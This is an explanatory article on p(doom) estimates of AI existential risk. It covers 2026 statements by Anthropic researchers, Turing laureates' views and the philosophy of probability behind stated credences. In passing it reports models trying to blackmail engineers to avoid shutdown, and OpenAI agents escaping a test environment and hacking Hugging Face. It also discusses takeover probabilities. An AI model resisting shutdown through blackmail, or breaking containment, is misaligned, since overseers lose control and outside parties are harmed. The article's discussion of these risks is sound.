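# Stated probabilities and academic hedging in talk about AI risk

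## What is p(doom), and how did it become a public number?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of event X. The term began on an internet forum in 2009 and caught on among AI researchers and journalists in 2023. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

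Hubinger was replying to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September Coxon resigned and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. In the passages quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon gave a deadline but no percentage. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, widened the outcome to extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" and gave no figure.

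Some outlets merged the two posts. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline, although the article names Hubinger and gives his ten-year window. The merged claim is stronger than either original because it assigns the same probability to a period less than half as long. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) correctly named Hubinger but wrongly called him a former employee.

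CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger, but its headline includes his "could" in the claim being given a probability. Read literally, the figure is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the chance that it does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) paraphrased him as giving the odds of extinction itself, the more natural reading of a figure with a time limit. His ">10%" is also only a lower bound, so someone who believed 60% could have written it truthfully. The estimate concerns future systems. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported, and did not explain how later ones might wipe people out.

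### Credences, hedges and calibration

Hubinger's short post expresses uncertainty about the future in two ways. In "AI could kill all humans", the word "could" is a hedge, a verbal qualification that expresses uncertainty without giving a number. Other hedges include "possible" and "cannot be ruled out". The ">10%" is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true).

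A credence describes its holder's state of mind. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom), gives the example of someone who says there is a 50% chance that a meeting will waste their time. They base the figure on what they know about the agenda and the people coming, not on a table of past meetings. The essay contrasts this with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could redo Graunt's calculation. Every p(doom) is a credence like the one about the meeting, whatever evidence the person weighed in reaching it.

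Credences can still be good or bad, and one test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of hundreds of different events and about a fifth of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is therefore a property of a long record of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

People who prefer numbers usually complain that hedges hide disagreement. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, gives the example of two people who both call themselves optimistic about AI, when one means a p(doom) below 1% and the other means a p(doom) below 20%. Coxon made a harsher version of the complaint, alleging in his post that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and express fear in private.

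The habit of stating credences is strongest in the safety community, the researchers, forecasters and writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them have ties to the rationalist movement or to effective altruism. Rationalists, whose movement grew up around the forum LessWrong, treat reasoning with explicit probabilities as a skill to practise. Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and often compare options by multiplying probabilities by stakes. Many academic researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields decline to put a number on an event without precedent and use hedged language instead.

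The two groups are informal and overlap a good deal, because they differ in how they talk about risk and one person can have both habits. Scott Aaronson, a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a range of 5% to 50% in October 2026. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto who once led a safety team at Anthropic, gave 85% in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives 10–20% but also told CNN that anyone producing such figures is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Some of the sharpest critics of p(doom) think AI may well kill everyone.

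### From a forum comment to the evening news

The earliest known use of the term came from a sceptic. On 25 May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler wrote in a LessWrong comment, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." Tyler was writing about doom in general, gave the Doomsday Clock, the astronomer Martin Rees and Al Gore as examples, and suggested that doom attracts attention and sells. A year later Tyler used the term about AI, warning readers not to take p(doom) from an organisation that wanted their donations to save the world.

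It is unclear how the term spread after that. LessWrong readers who searched for it found no uses between Tyler's comments and late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Shah may have heard it in private conversation or coined it independently.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that spring and summer Hinton and other prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI. Researchers signed an open letter on the danger, and according to Cosmos Institute, p(doom) began to turn from a rationalist in-joke into a public metric with that letter. By July journalists were writing guides to the term. Reporters asked chief executives and officials for their p(doom), and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, answered with about 15%. In 2024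 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom).

Hubinger's figure was new in 2026 mainly to the public. Axios pointed out that well-known people in the industry had given similar or higher numbers for years. Among them was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase is much looser than "kill all humans", and the quote includes no date. It would be a mistake, though an easy one to make with p(doom), to conclude from the two figures that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger.

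### One set of beliefs, several numbers

A p(doom) figure alone doesn't specify three things, one of which is the outcome. *Disambiguating Doom*, an early attempt to clarify the word, distinguishes the deaths of billions of people from human extinction, and both from the loss of most of the future's potential value, which can happen without anyone dying. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two hypothetical people with the same figure. One expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow loss of control in which everyone may live very well. Preventing these outcomes would plausibly take different measures.

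The meaning of p(doom) also depends on the deadline. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists time frames from the next five to ten years to the next two centuries, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end but some later kind of AI will be very hard to control can sincerely give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

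Estimates also differ in what they assume. Some speakers mean the overall chance of catastrophe, while others mean the chance if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026 for the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives. Hubinger's post stated no such condition.

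Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds AGI by 2040, and a 20% chance that, if so, an existential catastrophe follows almost at once. She thinks half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, while in the other half people live on with no say over their future. Without AGI she sees no danger from AI worth counting. Then, reading the upright bar as "given":

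P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(catastrophe | AGI by 2040) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The same beliefs can produce different p(doom) figures, depending on the question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came by then, and a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Her p(doom) for 2040 is 10% (0.5 × 0.2). She would answer 20% if an interviewer asked how dangerous AGI would be if it came by 2040, and 5% (0.10 × 0.5) if asked for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. If she also thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100 and equally dangerous whenever it comes, her p(doom) for the century is 18% (0.9 × 0.2).

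People can also arrive at the same p(doom) from very different beliefs. A person who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 and gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe has a p(doom) of 10%. So does a person who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving and is certain that it would be fatal. They disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. The first might be persuaded to lower their estimate by better evidence on safety methods, the second only by evidence that AGI is further off. King points out that whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align are separate questions, and that people who compare only their p(doom) can talk past each other on all three.

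In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published a list of probabilities after seeing people misinterpret some numbers he had given on a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, counting deaths from wars and terrorism in the upheaval as well as from takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly in that period. News coverage that spring reduced this to a 50% chance of "doom". Christiano's estimate of takeover also depended on what people do about the risk. He put the chance of a takeover by systems that humans themselves build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

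By this standard, Hubinger's post was better specified than most because it named an outcome and a time limit, though headline writers left out the time limit.

### Should people stop using it?

King's essay is the best-known argument for retiring the term p(doom), and King wants AI development slowed because of the danger. The essay objects that the term is ambiguous and that the number persuades badly. King thinks most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI might kill everyone odd, and tend to reject both when they hear them together. Campaigners on climate change, nuclear war and asteroids, King argues, convinced the public without leading with specific numbers, which they mostly kept to academic settings. A worse problem, in King's view, is that insiders use a high p(doom) to show that they belong, while opponents use the word "doomer" to dismiss everyone at once.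 King recommends spelling out the exact event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and telling everyone else in ordinary words that the technology is risky.

King calls all this "complete speculation", informed by long arguments on Twitter, and offers no measurements of how audiences react. Such measurements are necessary to support the point about persuasion, but not the one about ambiguity.

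Others object that the number encourages fatalism. The physicist Michael Nielsen, cited in *What is "p(doom)"?*, thinks people in the industry treat the probability as fixed, whatever they choose to do. A related problem is that some people report a low p(doom) because they expect governments and companies to see the danger and slow down, and their listeners then take the low figure as a reason not to act.

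Liron Shapira asks guests on his interview show, *Doom Debates*, for their p(doom), and has defended the question on LessWrong against a later critic who called it a dumb meme. He conceded that arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste everyone's time if everybody's figure lay between 10% and 90%. But he says that more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or reject the question, and that their views on policy often follow from their response. His example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who answered over 90%, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who answered under 0.1%. Shapira thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a single yes or no, but that it is the bit to get first. Guests on a debate show are hardly a representative sample, and the question is also the show's tagline, so his tally proves little about people in general.

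Tegmark's and Ball's estimates differ by a factor of more than 900, whereas the researcher with the 2040 forecast moved only between 5% and 20% as the question changed. This partly supports Shapira. A commenter on King's essay gave an example of how the number can mislead. Alice and Bob both think that humanity will very likely lose control to AI, and that the AI will probably leave people alive. Alice counts loss of control as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only deaths and says 5%, so Alice wrongly concludes that he expects humans to stay in charge. A stated p(doom) roughly indicates a speaker's position once both sides agree on what counts as doom, but it can badly mislead before then.

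*In partial defence of p(doom)* claims even less for the number. Its author would ask someone building models at a leading AI company for their p(doom) and use the answer to decide what to discuss next. If the answer is below 1%, the author assumes the person probably has not met the arguments and starts there. If it is 80%, they can skip the arguments and discuss what a person in that job ought to do. In both cases the useful part is asking "why?" afterwards, and the author sees little use in the number between people who already know the basics. The author's own figure is about 80%, though they warn that they are "widely uncalibrated on such things".

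## Which Turing Award winners give a number, and which decline?

The Turing Award is the highest prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. They disagree publicly about whether AI might kill everyone. Hinton gives a number and calls it a guess. Bengio gave one in 2023 but has since relied on arguments that don't require one. LeCun dismisses the danger in terms that imply a far lower and far more confident estimate than Hinton's or Bengio's.

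### Hinton's 10%

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, the BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton whether he agreed that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he replied, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026). "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The article paraphrased his estimate as "over 10%", which was the interviewer's figure. The economist Tim Harford (2026) quoted both sentences in his newspaper column *The problem with P(doom)*, agreed with the second, and asked what a sensible estimate would look like.

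Hinton doubts all such estimates because people have never before made something that may soon be smarter than they are. But in the same interview he called an estimate of 1% foolish, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he has in mind a rough range that excludes 1% but is too vague to separate 10% from 20%.

Hinton's estimate has changed less than the time period it covers. 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese commentary, dates his first estimate of about 10% to 2023. In December 2024 BBC radio asked whether he had changed his mind. He said not really, giving "10% to 20%" for extinction within thirty years. The former British chancellor Sajid Javid remarked that the number was going up, and Hinton agreed that any change was upward. dig.watch's conference summary *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he estimated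 a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. On Newsnight he said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

A shorter period makes the same percentage a stronger claim. If the risk is equal every year, a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, while a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, three times as much. If that higher risk lasted for three decades, the total would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Someone who saw only "10%" in 2023 and "10%" in 2026 could easily miss the change. Hinton has never set out his views this way. He calls his figure a wild guess, so he would probably not want anyone to calculate much from it.

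In 2024 Hinton said that his own view of the arguments would put the existential risk above 50%, but that he gives a lower figure because other people whose judgement he respects think the danger is smaller. His 10–20% therefore partly reflects his colleagues' opinions. Adjusting for disagreement is reasonable, but it means that his figure and his colleagues' figures are not independent evidence.

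### The argument with Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In September 2026 he began to attack Hinton's figure by name. The journalist Ezra Klein asked him on his podcast about a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, a looser outcome than the extinction discussed on Newsnight. Huang answered that the 10% was "not grounded on science" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*) and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He called such predictions hurtful and said they could scare young people away from college by convincing them that AI will leave them without jobs.

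Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reported that Huang also called the warnings irresponsible and attacked Hinton's record, citing his old advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had said in 2016 that deep learning would plainly outperform radiologists within five years, and hospitals still employ many of them. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's timing, and a reason to discount the ten-year window more than the danger itself. But one famous miss is weak evidence for Huang's claim that "all of his predictions have been wrong". A miss also counts more against a forecast made with near certainty than against a forecast of 10%, since an event with a 10% chance should usually not happen.

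Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific and only wanted people to see that the danger is serious. He compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody who knew the odds would board. Constantin gives Hinton's existing estimate as 10–20% for the coming decades, but it is unclear whether Hinton restated it to the newspaper.

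On this account, Hinton uses the number much like an adjective, to say "serious" in a way that people can't mistake for "remote". That partly answers Huang, because a speaker who never claimed to have measured anything can't be faulted for measuring badly. But if 10% only means "serious", 5% or 30% would have done equally well, and listeners who compare Hinton's figure with someone else's are reading more into it than he meant.

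The bus comparison would still work with a risk well below 10%, as long as Hinton is confident that the risk isn't tiny. Most people would refuse to board at 1%, and probably at 0.1%, because an ordinary bus journey is so much safer than that. The comparison also assumes that people lose little by staying off the bus. Huang thinks AI will create jobs and benefit society broadly, so for him forgoing it would be a real loss.

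Huang had meanwhile given his own number. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, quoted him as saying there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. Huang cited no research for that either. Taken literally, 0% is the most extreme estimate possible, because no evidence could change it, but he presumably meant that the chance is too small to worry about. His estimate also covered only the few years to 2030, so it doesn't strictly contradict Hinton's longer-range figure, though Huang plainly rejects that too.

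According to 字母榜, Hinton responded to Huang's zero by saying that nobody can assess the risk scientifically, so everyone relies on intuition, and people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests. Nvidia does profit from AI development, but Huang has made a similar accusation against the other side, suggesting that some of the alarm serves to generate business for cybersecurity companies. A financial interest is a reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't make either man's figure more or less accurate.

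Huang and Hinton agree that containing AI experiments matters, even though Huang puts the risk at 0% and Hinton at 10–20%. Klein's interview was largely about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dina reported that Huang said "we have to shut the labs down" if they cannot contain their experiments. Huang also supported outside safety auditors. On the day his Guardian interview appeared, Hinton signed a letter with some 400 scientists calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The two differ about who should enforce containment, since Revell reported that Huang prefers existing laws to new AI regulation.

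### Bengio's move away from a figure

Yoshua Bengio signed the same letter. Lists of p(doom) figures have often given his as 20%. That number comes from a July 2023 interview with the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, in which he said he had arrived at around a 20% probability that things turn out catastrophic. "Catastrophic" covers more than extinction, so his figure and Hinton's are not estimates of quite the same thing.

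By October 2025 Bengio had replaced his estimate with a threshold. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that extinction, or even the destruction of democracy, would be so bad that a 1% chance of it was unacceptable. By that reasoning, people should act the same way whether the true figure is 1%, 20% or 50%. The argument still requires a judgement that the risk is not far below 1%, but that is easier to defend than an estimate of 20%, because an opponent has to show that the danger is very small, not just smaller than he said.

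The setting also affects how Bengio talks. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments. The first full edition, published in January 2025, gave no probability that people would lose control of AI. It recorded that some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. With its experts so divided, the report could hardly adopt its chair's number. Whether Bengio seems to give a number or to hedge therefore depends on whether the reader starts with the interview or the report.

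### LeCun's asteroid

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has said that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in October 2024 whether AI would soon be smart enough to threaten people, he called the idea "complete B.S." His main reasons are that language models don't really understand the physical world and can't plan or reason well, that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, and that engineers will build later systems with objectives and guardrails that keep them under control.

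Lists of p(doom) figures usually give LeCun's as "under 0.01%", but his comparison with an asteroid strike implies a much lower number. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs arrives about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of one in a given century is around one in a million, a hundredth of 0.01%. He may only have meant "absurdly unlikely", just as Hinton means "serious" by his number.

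Even 0.01% is a bold estimate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are 1 to 9 at 10% and 1 to 9,999 at 0.01%. Moving someone from 10% to 0.01% would take evidence about 1,100 times as likely to appear if AI is safe as if it is going to be fatal. LeCun can reply that nobody should have started near 10%, because a story about a machine that doesn't yet exist deserves a tiny probability until someone produces evidence for it. That is a respectable answer, but it moves the dispute to the starting probability, and his low number still needs as much support as Hinton's.

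LeCun's reasons don't obviously justify that much confidence. The weaknesses of language models are a good argument about the next few years but a weaker one about the systems that come after them, which LeCun himself is trying to build. His claim about guardrails is a prediction that engineers will succeed at something they haven't yet done. According to dig.watch's summary of the session, Hinton pointed out in July 2025 that language models were already showing worrying behaviour, such as trying to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Blackmail in tests is a long way from extinction, but it counts against an estimate as confident as one in ten thousand.

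### The laureates who give no number

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign. The statement contains no probability, so people with very different estimates, or none, could sign it. Other signatories included the Turing laureates Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, and Joseph Sifakis, who works on proving that computer systems behave correctly.

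Andrew Barto signed as well. He and Richard Sutton later shared the 2024 award for developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. When they received it in March 2025, Barto criticised companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards. He called this bad engineering practice but gave no odds of disaster.

Sutton is harder to classify. In a 2023 talk he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. He defended the inevitability again in 2025, arguing that no single world authority exists to stop it, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't halt at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain power over time. Many people in the safety community would call some versions of that future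 an existential catastrophe. Sutton considers it likely and isn't especially worried, so readers would learn more about his values than about his forecast from any p(doom) he gave.

Judea Pearl won the 2011 award for work on reasoning with probability and on cause and effect, so he might be the laureate best placed to give a careful estimate. When the writer Martin Ford asked him about the danger in 2018, he gave a comparison instead of a number. He said that people are breeding a new species of intelligent animal, which will be tame at first but will eventually act for itself, and that they ought to be apprehensive. Andrew Yao, the 2000 laureate and the best-known computer scientist in China, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Hinton and Bengio. It warned that unchecked progress in AI "could" end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, but gave no percentage.

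| Laureate | How worried | Number in the statements above |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Very | 10–20%, which he calls a guess |
| Bengio | Very | About 20% in 2023; later a 1% threshold |
| LeCun | Hardly at all | Less than the chance of an asteroid doing it |
| Sutton | Little, though he expects AI to succeed humanity | None |
| Barto | Enough to sign the 2023 statement | None |
| Pearl | Apprehensive | None |
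| Yao | Very | None |

Scientists who won't give a number don't always think the risk is small, though listeners often assume they do. Barto, Pearl, Yao, Hellman and Sifakis are counterexamples. LeCun, the least worried person in the table apart from Sutton, made the most extreme probability claim. But the table is not a sound basis for calculating a correlation. About eighty people have won the Turing Award, and most have said little about extinction. Several of the worried ones appear here because they signed a public warning, which tilts the sample towards concern. Leaving out a number is also different from refusing to give one. Barto and Yao may never have had to answer the question, whereas Hinton gets it in nearly every interview.

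### A mathematician who does without the estimate

Mathematicians faced the same choice in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up his research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers explained on his blog on 16 October that he had accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone that a particular position on the risk is right.

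He is nevertheless willing to do a calculation with it. Just after describing Tsimerman's view that the problem needs all hands on deck, Gowers writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. With a little over 8.2 billion people alive, the sum is:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × population = 0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million

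The argument does not depend on the overall probability of extinction. Going from 10% to 9.9% saves as many lives in expectation as going from 50% to 49.9%, so a person can use the argument without choosing between Hinton's figure and a much higher one. This holds only if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a tenth of one per cent of the existing risk, the expected saving depends on the size of that risk. With a 10% risk, the reduction is 0.01 points and the expected saving falls to about 820,000 lives.

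The argument also still depends partly on estimates. A risk smaller than 0.1% can't be reduced by 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 0.01%, the figure people attribute to LeCun, eliminating it would save 820,000 lives in expectation, a tenth of what Gowers counts for a small reduction. The 0.1-point reduction is itself a guess about what mathematicians can achieve, a question at least as unprecedented as the one he declines to answer. Gowers rightly makes it conditional, but anyone using it to decide whether to change careers would have to judge how likely the condition is.

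Gowers admits that he had avoided reading about AI risk because he was afraid of what he would feel obliged to do if he came to believe in it. He gives the example of a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, which he notes is not an extreme position in some circles. He asks whether, if he believed that, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

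## Why do some researchers assign a probability to anything while others refuse?

Jensen Huang took a side in a roughly century-old argument about probability when he complained that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science". Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so people can assign one to anything, including an event that has never happened. Others hold that a probability is how often something happens over a long series of similar cases, so a one-off event doesn't have one. Researchers who decline to give a p(doom) often sound like the second group, though some of them use the first group's mathematics every day.

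### Probability as a price

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, set out the first view in 1926. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar position independently, and the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Augustus De Morgan, who had already written in 1847 that by degree of probability we really mean degree of belief. Ramsey and de Finetti added a way to measure that belief.

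De Finetti measured a person's credence by the price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell a bet. If her price is 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if someone builds AGI by 2040 and nothing otherwise, her credence in AGI by 2040 is 0.3. This method doesn't require any record of past AGIs.

Ramsey saw that money is a poor measuring stick, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one and people can't be bothered with tiny bets. He started from preferences instead. Suppose someone would rather have a holiday than a weekend at work. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the work on tails, or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The coin then gives a scale for her values, since anything she likes exactly as much as the coin toss lies halfway between the holiday and the work. To find her credence in some claim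 X, look for an outcome A that she likes exactly as much as a gamble that gives her B if X is true and C if it is false:

P(X) = (value of A − value of C) / (value of B − value of C)

Suppose a gamble gives a person B if X is true and C if X is false. If B is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0, and she values the gamble the same as something worth 3, her credence in X is 0.3.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if she had a single set of probabilities and picked the option with the best average outcome, weighted by those probabilities. Ramsey had already said that, in a sense, every decision is a bet. A researcher who takes a job at an AI company, for example, is betting on how AI will turn out. Many people in the safety community conclude that those who refuse to state a probability act on one anyway and might as well say it.

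That conclusion goes further than Savage's theorem, which covers only people whose preferences meet his conditions. Many people's preferences don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even when they do, the same choices can also be described without probabilities.

### What a Dutch book proves

On the subjective view, people can have a credence about anything, but there are limits on how their credences fit together. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.6 that someone will build AGI by 2040 and a credence of 0.6 that nobody will. By de Finetti's definition, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if AGI arrives by then, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so she gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If her credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets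 from her for 80 cents and she would have to pay him $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can construct one against anybody whose betting prices break the basic rules of probability. The rules are that no probability is below 0, that a certain truth has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two incompatible events happening is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

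The betting argument tests only whether a person's credences are consistent. A credence of 0.1 in an AI catastrophe and 0.9 in its absence passes, but so does 0.0001 with 0.9999, or 0.99 with 0.01. A bookmaker therefore can't guarantee a profit by betting against either Hinton or LeCun. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person could even be certain that this very sentence rules the universe and still pass.

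The argument also doesn't show that people must have a credence. It assumes a person has a single price at which she would either buy or sell. Someone who would buy the AGI ticket only below 20 cents and sell it only above 60 has no such price, and someone who won't bet at all loses nothing.

Even people who do bet won't necessarily lose. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and give the inconsistent researcher a guaranteed profit. Many defenders therefore follow Ramsey and treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Owning both tickets is the same as owning a dollar, yet the researcher values the pair at $1.20, so the value she puts on something depends on how it is described.

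Brian Hedden found a subtler problem, which is that the argument assumes part of its own conclusion. It assumes that 60 cents is a fair price for someone with a credence of 0.6, because a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents balances a 0.4 chance of losing 60. But this researcher thinks her chance of losing is also 0.6. By her own credences, buying the first ticket is worth 0.6 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 cents, so she should turn it down.

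James Joyce, an American philosopher, gave another argument in 1998 that doesn't rely on bets. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the error of a credence can be measured as its squared distance from the truth. The researcher's two credences of 0.6 have a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not AGI arrives. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a total error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way, so she could get closer to the truth without learning anything about AI. Joyce proved that every inconsistent set of credences has a consistent alternative with a smaller error whatever turns out to be true, for any measure of error that meets some plausible conditions. This doesn't show that 0.5 is the right credence, since 0.9 and 0.1 would have an even smaller error if AGI does arrive.

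### Events that happen only once

Frequentists define probability by counting. Writing about the share of births that are male, John Venn said that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician, later gave a stricter definition. He defined a probability as the share that an outcome approaches in an endless series of trials, provided that no rule for choosing trials before their outcomes are known would change the share. In his life insurance example, 1.1% of insured men die in the year after they turn forty, and that figure is a fact about the group. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a single man, "has no meaning at all for us".

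To a strict frequentist, p(doom) has no meaning, because humanity can go extinct only once and nobody has a list of civilisations that built superintelligence from which to count the failures. A strict frequentist who declines to give a number does so because they think no such number exists, not to hide an opinion.

Hardly anyone could apply the strict version consistently, however. Von Mises required an endless series, so under his definition a million insured men have no probability of death either. Counting only cases that have happened avoids this problem, but then a coin tossed once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed has none, even though a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter.

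Frequencies also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases someone chooses to count. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether an actuary groups him with men, non-smokers or, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. An insurer can compare several large classes, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has to decide whether superintelligence is more like earlier inventions or a new species, and counting cases can't settle that.

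### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

A person can doubt p(doom) without thinking that one-off events have no probability. Two economists published books in 1921 that offer ways to express this doubt. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst faces a risk and can treat the breakages as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory faces uncertainty, because there is no large group of similar decisions to count. AI catastrophe looks like a clear case of what economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

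Knight described someone in the manufacturer's position as forming an estimate, and even judging how likely it is to be right. Unlike the champagne maker, though, the manufacturer can't check the estimate against a record. Savage's theory doesn't allow for this distinction, because it derives both people's probabilities from their choices in the same way.

John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* distinguished how strongly the evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is, which Keynes called the weight of an argument. A single credence doesn't separate the two. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

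Two coins show the difference. One has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. The other comes from a factory that makes biased coins, with every degree of bias equally common. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of another head stays at about 50% for the first coin but rises to about 92% for the second.

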